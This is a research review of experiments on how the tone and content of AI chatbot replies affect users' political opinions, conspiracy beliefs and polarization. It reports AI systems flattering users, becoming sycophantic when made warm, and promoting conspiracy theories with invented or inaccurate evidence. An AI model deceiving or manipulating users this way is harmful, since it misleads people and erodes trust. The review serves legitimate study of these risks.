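# The emotional tone of AI replies on divisive issues and its effect on users

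## What counts as the tone of an AI reply, and how is its effect measured?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to discuss politics, conspiracy theories and other contested subjects. The tone of a reply is the feeling and attitude towards the user that it conveys. A reply about immigration or abortion can be warm, neutral, emotional, sarcastic or hostile, and the same information can be given in different tones. Since about 2023, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how tone affects whether people change their minds, how they feel about their opponents, whether they trust the assistant and whether they become more willing to reconsider.

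Developers have a good deal of control over tone. An assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of writing to produce text, and a developer can steer that model with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions for how the chatbot should behave. Adding a few sentences to the prompt can make the same model gentle or rude with every user. In most experiments on tone, researchers write several system prompts, give each group of participants a chatbot running on a different one, and compare the groups afterwards.

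### Tone, stance, evidence and agreement

A reply's tone is easily confused with its stance, its evidence, or its agreement with the user. Stance is the position the reply takes on the disputed question, evidence is the facts and reasons it offers for that position, and agreement is whether the stance matches the user's own.

Suppose a user writes that the United States needs far stricter gun laws because there are basically no limits on who can buy a gun. Here are five possible replies.

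| Tone | Reply | Facts | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Federal law already bars most people with felony convictions from having a gun, and licensed dealers have to run background checks. Enforcing those rules should come before passing new ones." | Both | Against the user |
| Receptive | "I understand why this matters to you, and I see your concern about who can buy a gun. Federal law already bars most people with felony convictions from having one, and licensed dealers have to run background checks. I think enforcing those rules should perhaps come before passing new ones." | Both | Against the user |
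| Emotional | "It makes me so sad and frustrated to read this. Federal law already bars most people with felony convictions from having a gun, and licensed dealers have to run background checks. Enforcing those rules has to come before passing new ones!" | Both | Against the user |
| Sarcastic | "Oh brilliant, no limits at all! Except that federal law already bars most people with felony convictions from having a gun, and licensed dealers have to run background checks. But sure, let's pass new rules before enforcing those." | Both | Against the user |
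| Warm through agreement | "You're so right, and it's completely understandable that you feel this way. The country does need far stricter gun laws." | None | With the user |

The neutral, receptive, emotional and sarcastic replies contain the same two facts and reach the same conclusion, so they differ almost entirely in tone. The exception is the receptive reply, where "I think" and "perhaps" soften the tone but also slightly weaken the stance. The "Oh brilliant" in the sarcastic reply comes from *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025), in which a language model wrote mocking counterarguments to people's political opinions.

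The agreeing reply is pleasant too, but only because it leaves out both facts and switches to the user's side. If users preferred it to the neutral reply, the comparison could not show whether they liked the kindness or being told they were right.

The word "validation" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean acknowledging a user's feeling, as in "I understand why this matters to you," which leaves the disagreement in place, or endorsing the user's view, as in "you're so right." Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees with or flatters users without warrant, so agreeing with a user who happens to be correct does not count.

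### Where the tones come from

Researchers took most of the friendly tones from earlier work on how people talk to each other. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) defined the term as language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They built an algorithm that identifies the wording people recognize as receptive, and turned it into a "receptiveness recipe" that writers can follow. Readers found messages written with the recipe more persuasive, and saw their writers as more desirable future collaborators. According to a later paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, acknowledgement ("I see your point about…"), agreement and hedges such as "perhaps" raise a text's receptiveness score, while negations such as "never" and limiting words such as "just" and "only" lower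 it. Because the recipe consists of words and phrases, it is easy to include in a system prompt.

Active listening means showing interest in what someone says by paraphrasing it and asking questions without judging. *The Power of Listening at Work* (Kluger and Itzchakov, 2021), a review of listening research, describes these behaviors. Kluger and Itzchakov avoid the term "active listening" because the psychologist Carl Rogers had used it for a sincere, empathic attitude, and they think businesses then reduced it to a set of techniques. They distinguish the listener's internal state (attention, comprehension and benevolent intention) from the outward signs of listening and from the speaker's impression of having been heard. A system prompt directly controls only the outward signs. The review also excludes written exchanges, so it left open whether its findings would apply to typed chats with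 an AI.

Deep canvassing is a technique from political campaigning in which canvassers visit voters at home, ask for their views, and swap personal stories with them without judging their answers. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested its effect on attitudes towards unauthorized immigrants. One group of voters got both the stories and the arguments, a second got the same arguments without the stories, and a third had a one-minute chat about something else. The full conversation slightly reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, while the arguments alone had no detectable effect.

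This result did not show whether warm listening itself persuades people, because the listening was combined with stories. In video conversations with 1,485 Americans, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened well. The story changed attitudes just as much without good listening, although good listening made people think better of the canvasser. A manner that people like in a human speaker therefore does not necessarily persuade them, which is a reason to measure liking and persuasion separately when the speaker is an AI.

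### A typical experiment

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel used what has become the usual design in two experiments with 1,035 US adults in early 2025. Participants first rated their position on gun regulation, the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit and energy policy. The survey then selected the issue on which each person held the most extreme view, and participants were asked to explain that view in at least three sentences. They then answered questions about how they felt towards people who disagreed with them.

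The survey then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot. All the chatbots ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and differed only in their system prompts. One argued against the participant's view in firm, unreceptive language. A second argued against it using the receptiveness recipe, and a third did the same but added active listening, mostly by asking questions. A fourth talked about firefighters. The second experiment left out the chatbot that was receptive without active listening. The participant's written opinion served as the opening message. After sending at least six messages, the participant answered the same questions again. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not that other people had a different version.

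Random assignment matters because people who would choose a sarcastic chatbot probably differ from people who would choose a gentle one. Assigning people at random makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute later differences to the chatbots.

### What the questions measure

Studies of conspiracy theories usually measure belief on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and had a language model condense it into one statement. Before and after the chat, participants rated their confidence that the statement was true, from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The effect is measured as the drop in that rating.

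Political opinions have no correct answer at one end of the scale, so researchers often measure issue polarization instead, meaning how far a person's opinion on a policy lies from the middle of the scale. Hruschka and Appel used 11-point scales with an extreme liberal position at one end and an extreme conservative one at the other. If the points run from 0 to 10, the midpoint is 5, and the calculation is:

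issue polarization = |rating − 5|

A user who wants much stricter gun laws might start at 1, which gives an issue polarization score of |1 − 5| = 4, and end at 3, which gives 2, a fall of 2 points. A gun-rights supporter at 9 also scores 4. The score measures how extreme an opinion is but not its direction, so a user who moved from 1 to 9 would show no change. A fall in issue polarization means that people became more moderate, which is related to persuasion but is not the same thing.

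Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other political side, or of people who disagree on an issue. The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Studies use it in different ways. Hruschka and Appel asked about a person who would disagree on the issue under discussion, so a higher rating means less polarization. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues measured the gap between a person's ratings of the two main parties. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. If they later rate their own party 70, the gap shrinks to 45, although they like the other party no better than before. A reader comparing two studies of affective polarization therefore has to check which measure each one used.

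Trust appears in two roles. Costello and colleagues asked about it only beforehand, with a single question on whether people generally trust new AI technologies, to see whether trusting people respond more to the chatbot. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment that measured trust in AI both before and after the chat, which makes it possible to see whether the conversation itself changed it. (That experiment used the system prompt to vary the chatbot's party and stance.)

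Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong or one's knowledge incomplete. Hruschka and Appel measured it by asking how far people agreed with four statements, one of them about being open to new information that might change their view. This is a self-report, and people can easily say they are open-minded. Some studies add outcomes that are harder to fake. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues had three coders mark whether participants' written replies were disrespectful or offered a compromise, and recorded who clicked a link to read more about the issue.

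### Control chats, manipulation checks and effect sizes

A control group chats with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters, because ratings can change without any argument. Experiments like these select people with strong views. Some of them will have given an unusually high rating the first time and will move back towards their normal level the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A friendly conversation might also change ratings by putting people in a better mood. The control group's ratings reflect both effects. Costello and colleagues used firefighters, the medical system and cats versus dogs as control topics. Conspiracy belief fell by 1.4 points in their control group, so only a larger drop can count as an effect of the arguments.

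*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a study that had no comparison group. All 500 participants talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that represented the other party, and rated that party on the feeling thermometer before and after. A warmer rating could therefore come from the conversation, from answering the question twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

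Still, comparing a conversation with a control chat shows only whether the conversation as a whole had an effect. To measure the effect of tone, researchers have to compare two chatbots that take the same stance in different tones.

A model may ignore its instructions, so researchers use a manipulation check to confirm that the tones differed as intended. Hruschka and Appel used software to score the receptive wording in the chats, and in the second experiment they also asked participants how well the AI had listened. The groups differed very widely on both measures. However, a manipulation check cannot rule out that something else changed along with the tone.

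Effect sizes make results on different scales comparable. The most common one, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In Hruschka and Appel's first experiment, thermometer ratings before the chat had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so a 5-point difference between groups is a d of roughly 0.2, and a 12-point difference is 0.5. The deep canvassing result above had a d of 0.08.

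The choice of standard deviation can greatly change the standardized effect size. In one of Costello and colleagues' conditions, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation was 15.6 before the chat, when participants had to score in the upper half of the belief scale, and 24.6 afterwards. Dividing the drop by the average of the two gives 0.54, the figure they report. Dividing it by the pre-chat standard deviation alone would give 0.70.

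A study that finds "no difference" between versions could also easily have missed a modest effect of tone. Costello and colleagues tested each altered version of their chatbot on about 130 to 160 people, enough to reliably detect differences in belief of 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the effect of the standard version.

### Why tone is hard to isolate

The replies in the gun example contain the same facts because someone wrote them that way. A chatbot told to be emotional will usually change what it says as well as how it says it. Costello and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, then had another model rate the opening messages. Factual rebuttal was 1.90 standard deviations lower than in the standard version, as intended, but the use of stories, metaphors and examples was 1.83 standard deviations higher. Any difference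 in effect between the two versions could come from the missing facts, the added stories or both.

Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues generated each part of a counterargument with its own prompt and then joined the parts, so that a sarcastic opening could not affect the quality of the evidence after it. One prompt was for a respectful or sarcastic tone, one for evidence or emotion, one for openness to compromise and one for party. Their comparison of respect with sarcasm therefore isolates the effect of tone unusually well, although participants read the result as a single post from a fictitious social media user, not as a reply from an AI. Their comparison of evidence with emotion cannot show what happens when a reply has both, because the emotional version expressed anger, sadness or frustration without giving any argument.

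Warmth tends to come with agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used rewriting instructions that required replies to use caring language and validate the user's feelings while preserving every fact, but models trained to be warm still became more sycophantic. The receptiveness measure has a similar problem. The algorithm in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* gives agreement and acknowledgement weights of about 0.26 each, and no other positive feature reaches 0.05, so a chatbot can earn a high score by conceding points. Words like "because" and "therefore" slightly lower the score, so the measure depends partly on how much a reply argues.

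No design removes every such difference at once. Kalla and Broockman's door-to-door conversations, for example, lasted about 11 minutes with the exchange of stories and 5 minutes without it. They could have added arguments to the shorter version to match the lengths, but then the two versions would have differed in their arguments.

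## Is it empathy or evidence that makes AI dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs?

A short conversation with an AI can make people much less sure of a conspiracy theory they believe. This might be because the AI persuades them with facts, because they think a machine is neutral and defer to it, or because its patient, non-judgmental tone makes them less defensive.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then talked with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot, either about the theory or, in the control group, about a neutral topic.

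In the conversations about the theory, the AI had the participant's reasons and rating, so it could respond to the particular evidence each participant had given. It was instructed to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the belief. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, participants who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial confidence in it. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, but their belief still fell by about 6 points more than the control group's. Belief in conspiracy theories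 that the conversation never mentioned also fell slightly.

The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant rebound either time. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about problems in a paper while the journal evaluates them. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and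 substantive size. In the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

Other experiments also support the finding. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that two independent experiments at Dartmouth College reproduced the results. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that AI dialogues reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which have a very long history.

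### Three explanations

The size of the effect surprised many psychologists, because conspiracy beliefs were widely thought to be hard to change with evidence. A common view is that conspiracy theories give people a sense of control or certainty, so believers have a motive to ignore facts that contradict them. Other methods tend to have smaller effects. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports a meta-analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations reduced belief only modestly.

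Costello, Pennycook and Rand thought that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and committed believers often know more about it than the people who argue with them. A language model can draw on enough information to address each person's own reasons. On this explanation, the AI's advantage is the evidence it can supply.

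Another explanation is that people trust AI as a source. The "machine heuristic" is the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is objective and has no agenda. A believer who would dismiss a journalist or a doctor as biased might accept the same argument from a computer.

The third explanation is tone. A chatbot doesn't reply with anger or mockery, and a user can admit a doubt to it without embarrassment. People who feel understood may have less need to defend themselves. In a canvassing experiment by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, good listening made people like the canvasser more but didn't make the canvasser more persuasive, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation. However, that experiment was about attitudes towards immigrants, and its canvassers were human.

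The 2024 experiments could not separate the effect of empathy from that of evidence, because everyone who discussed their theory received tailored facts from a polite AI that the researchers had described as neutral.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues repeated the original conversation and then removed or changed one feature at a time. They ran the first experiment on GPT-4 with 1,290 believers and the second on the newer GPT-5.2 with 903.

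| Experiment | Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| 1 | Inform only | The AI had to give accurate information, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Concise | The AI had to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| 1 | Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| 1 | Open about persuasion | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
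| 1 | General statement | The statement that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| 1 | Early rating | Participants rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard | Nothing | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single message | Participants read one tailored message and could not reply | 11.8 |
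| 2 | Control | The AI discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the no-facts version was clearly worse than the standard one at reducing belief. Its system prompt forbade counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, but still instructed the AI to make clear that it thought the theory was false, so the AI's stance was the same in both versions. In the no-facts version, about 6% of participants who started above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version.

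The inform-only version shows that the AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs without trying to persuade anyone. Its prompt asked for the main evidence about the theory and an explanation of which claims were true or false. Under the researchers' statistical assumptions, the results were about nine times as likely if this version and the standard one were equally effective as if they were not.

The concise version used about half as many words and made a third fewer factual claims, again with no detectable loss of effect. This counts against the idea that the AI simply overwhelms people with information.

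The debate version did not test a hostile tone. Participants read that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other, but the AI kept its standard system prompt, which didn't tell it to be more combative. The same text described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental," a phrase that appeared in every version of the first experiment. The result shows that people can change their minds even when they expect an argument, but it leaves open how they would react to an AI that was rude to them.

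The general-statement and early-rating versions checked whether the way the researchers measured belief had created the effect, and found no sign that it had.

In the second experiment, the standard conversation reduced belief by about 13 points more than the control chat, and the single message reduced it by about 10 points more. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. A single message can still be kind, but it gives the AI no time to build a relationship or show interest in what the person says next, so most of the effect evidently does not depend on those things.

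### Facts without rapport, and rapport without facts

For the question of tone, the most useful comparison is between the AI's messages in each version. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, from "none" to "high." These included presenting conflicting evidence, citing credible sources, building rapport, finding common ground and telling stories. Many of the strategies tended to occur together, so the researchers combined the ratings into five broader scores.

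Of these scores, rapport and factual rebuttal matter most here. Rapport covers validating the participant (without endorsing the theory), finding shared values, staying patient and paying attention to the feelings behind the belief. Factual rebuttal covers contradicting evidence, alternative explanations and flaws in the participant's reasoning. The table gives the differences from the standard version in standard deviations (SD).

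| Version | Rapport | Factual rebuttal | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 10.9 |
| Inform only | 1.42 SD lower | 0.17 SD lower (not significant) | 11.6 |
| Concise | 1.12 SD lower | 0.35 SD lower | 13.8 |
| No facts | 0.03 SD lower (not significant) | 1.90 SD lower | 3.8 |

GPT-4 dropped most of the rapport but kept the facts when it had no instruction to persuade, and also in the concise version. In both cases, conspiracy beliefs fell as much as in the standard version. When the prompt ruled out facts, GPT-4 offered as much rapport as in the standard version, but most of the effect disappeared.

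The no-facts version made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. A factual reply to someone who doubted the moon landings could explain that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along the top to hold it out. The no-facts version instead used analogies and appealed to people's feelings. For example, it asked people who believed a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks to think of the victims and first responders. This is an appeal to empathy in the ordinary sense of the word, and it did little to change beliefs.

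The researchers also tested whether belief fell further after messages that relied more on a given strategy, adjusting for the version and the other scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with an extra fall of 4.9 points, and the same increase in the use of sources and experts with an extra fall of 3.2 points. For rapport, the difference was close to zero, with a range of about −2 to 2 points. Stories and appeals to empathy were not associated with a larger fall either.

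This second analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because nobody randomly assigned the amount of rapport within a version. The AI was replying to what each person had written, so it may have been gentler with people who sounded angry or upset. If those people were also harder to persuade, a real benefit of rapport might not show up in the data.

Participants' own explanations also support the role of facts. Those whose belief had fallen overwhelmingly said they were persuaded by facts, logic and answers to their own points, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. Those whose belief had not fallen often complained of thin evidence or bias. However, people do not always know what changed their minds, and it is more flattering to credit the facts than the AI's kindness.

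### How much could tone still matter?

*Just the Facts* provides good evidence that AI dialogues can greatly reduce conspiracy beliefs without rapport, and that rapport without facts is not enough to do so. Tone could still affect the size of the reduction.

One reason is that the groups were too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 6 points. For the inform-only version, the estimated difference ranged from 3.7 points less effective to 4.9 points more effective. Losing most of the rapport could therefore have reduced the effect by about a third without the researchers noticing, which would be a small reduction (d of roughly 0.2).

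The experiments also covered a narrow range of tones. No version was warmer than the standard one, and none was cold, sarcastic or insulting. The low-rapport versions were merely businesslike, and the drop in rapport was a side effect of instructions about something else. An AI that tried hard to make people feel heard might do better than any version in the study, and a contemptuous one might do much worse.

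The no-facts prompt, by contrast, changed too much at once. Some participants may have found the added stories and emotional appeals manipulative or irrelevant. Costello and colleagues also accept that "facts" here covers several features, such as specific claims and citations, and that they cannot tell from their design which matters most.

A conspiracy theory makes a claim about what happened, so evidence can in principle settle it. Opinions on abortion or taxes also depend on values, so tone might play a different role there.

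### Does it matter that the speaker is a machine?

Trust in AI seems to help a little. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that each extra point on a seven-point trust question added about 2 points to the effect. But among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, conspiracy belief still fell by almost 11 points more than in the control group.

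Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert," though both groups were talking to GPT-4o. They also randomly assigned the model either a neutral style or one that closely imitated a human conversation partner.

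Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points overall. Belief fell by about 5 points among participants who had instead named another kind of doubtful belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

The label did not convince everyone in the "expert" group. In what they wrote later, 45% clearly showed they thought they had been talking to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The study is also a limited test of tone, because a reply can sound human without being warm. Still, people did not need to believe they were talking to a neutral machine for the dialogue to reduce their conspiracy beliefs.

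A later study found that the AI label can even make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, and others believed it was a journalist or a student in training. The chatbot's instructions were the same in both cases. Belief fell by about 7 points under the AI label and about 13 under the human one.

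Participants rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their pride, the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier studies, especially on questions of health.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Excluding doubters from only one group could make the human label look more effective than it was, although the excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief.

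Perceived neutrality may matter even if being a machine does not. In Ballot and colleagues' study, people who saw their conversation partner as more neutral changed their beliefs more. But they rated its neutrality after the conversation, so they may have called the partner neutral because it had convinced them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people given reason to think an AI was politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive.

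### Do the facts have to be true?

If people respond to evidence, it matters whether they can tell good evidence from bad. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it.

In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size was not significant. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. One participant initially rated their belief that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior at 49 out of 100. After a conversation full of invented evidence, the rating rose to 99. The researchers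 then had the AI correct its false claims, as they did for everyone it had misled, and the rating fell to 10.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. The increase in belief from conversations promoting the theory shrank to 4.6 points, while conversations against it still reduced belief by 11 points. The increase was smaller partly because the AI failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, and often argued against it instead.

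Newer models differed widely in the fourth experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Given these results, the evidence explanation now means that people respond to specific, relevant claims that look like evidence, which they have little chance to check during a conversation. Even true claims can mislead if the AI selects them carefully. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI still raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments, and by 5 in the third.

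The first experiment also offers some evidence about tone. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Its manner may have had little to do with these ratings, because participants had chosen a theory they found half plausible and this AI was partly agreeing with them. Yet on average it did not change people's beliefs more than the AI that challenged the theory. The challenging AI was also more likely to change belief by 40 points or more, which happened in 16% of the people who talked to it, compared with 7% for the AI that promoted the theory.

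### Do people learn to judge claims for themselves?

Correcting a person's false belief through an AI dialogue does not necessarily make them better at spotting the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines with images were real or AI-generated. After each first judgment, participants discussed the item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could search the web. Using a prompt adapted from the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the chatbot acknowledged the participant's reasoning, presented evidence and argued for the correct answer.

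Participants' accuracy improved by 21% on average while they had the AI's help. In each session, they also judged new items alone after the conversations, and on these they did 15.3% worse in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they missed more of the fakes. Their accuracy before the conversations did not change significantly over the month, so there was no sign that they had learned a lasting skill.

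The decline needs to be confirmed in a larger study, since each person judged only a few new items per session. Rani and colleagues suspected in advance that confident, ready-made answers would discourage people from checking for themselves. Their chatbot always argued for an answer, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have learned more from one that mostly asked questions.

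## Do emotional appeals from an AI change political opinions more than facts do?

So far, chatbots instructed to rely on facts have usually changed political opinions at least as much as chatbots instructed to tell stories, appeal to moral values or stir up feelings. One might reasonably have expected the opposite, because political opinions rest partly on values. But the advantage of facts is small and varies between models, and it seems to disappear when the aim is to get people to act.

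### Eight persuasion strategies

The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments involving 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

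In each conversation, the AI's prompt contained one of eight strategies, chosen at random.

| Strategy | What the AI had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, by any means | – |
| Information | Present many facts and plenty of evidence | 2.29 higher |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from UK parliamentary debates | At most 1.37 higher |
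| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important people | At most 1.37 higher |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | At most 1.37 higher |
| Mega | Choose freely among the other strategies | At most 1.37 higher |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the user's core moral values | Lower |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views and listen before arguing | Lower |

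The 1.37-point figure is for the second-best strategy, so the figures for the four strategies in the middle of the table are no higher than that.

The information prompt, the most effective strategy, raised agreement by 10.6 points. The basic prompt, which gave the AI no particular strategy, raised it by 8.3 points, almost four-fifths as much.

Deep canvassing, the strategy closest to a warm, attentive tone, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. This doesn't necessarily mean that listening puts people off, because the conversations averaged seven turns, and an AI that spends the first few asking questions has fewer left for its arguments.

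The result is still surprising, because Kalla and Broockman found the opposite in door-to-door canvassing, where exchanging stories changed voters' attitudes but arguments alone did not. One possible reason is that human canvassers can talk about their own lives, while an AI has to invent personal experiences or borrow other people's. Another possible reason is that the canvassers were trying to reduce hostility towards a group of people, while most of the AI conversations were about policies.

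### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues thought the information prompt worked because it added more claims to the conversation. To test this, they had GPT-4o pick out every checkable statement. "Licensed dealers have to run background checks" would count, but "enforcing those rules should come first" would not. It found 466,769 of these claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87, where the maximum is 1).

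Across the eight prompts, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with a very wide plausible range of 0.05 to 0.99. The number of claims also helped explain why some models were more persuasive than others. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions in the three experiments.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when they had to supply more information. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one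 experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The same trade-off appeared when the prompt did not change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also picked the combinations of model, prompt and training that they expected to be most persuasive. These changed opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

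The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. Conversations with more inaccurate claims also had more claims overall, and once the researchers accounted for the total, inaccuracy had no additional effect on persuasion. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. However, that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. An AI can persuade people with invented evidence, as the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories showed.

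### Polite canvassers in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI canvassers during real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the US experiment, in which 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them. The chatbot had to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew it would try to persuade them.

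People who talked to a chatbot that backed their preferred candidate became slightly more supportive of that candidate. The shift was larger among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the effect was about three times as large as in the United States, according to Science in Poland.

Some participants in Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that could not use facts. This restriction reduced the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. If these chatbots were as polite as the others, courtesy and everything else besides facts produced only about a fifth of the effect in Poland.

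Here too, some of the chatbots' factual claims were inaccurate. Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the political right.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that forbidding a model to use facts may make its replies worse in general, so the drop in persuasion may not be due only to the missing facts. The same objection applies to the no-facts version in *Just the Facts*.

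### When the information prompt backfires

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding an instruction to use facts, rather than by taking facts away. In two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage or about letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college tuition that states charge their own residents. Half the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half had the same information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues used. The table shows how much each chatbot increased the share of people who took its side, compared with people who had no political conversation.

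| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
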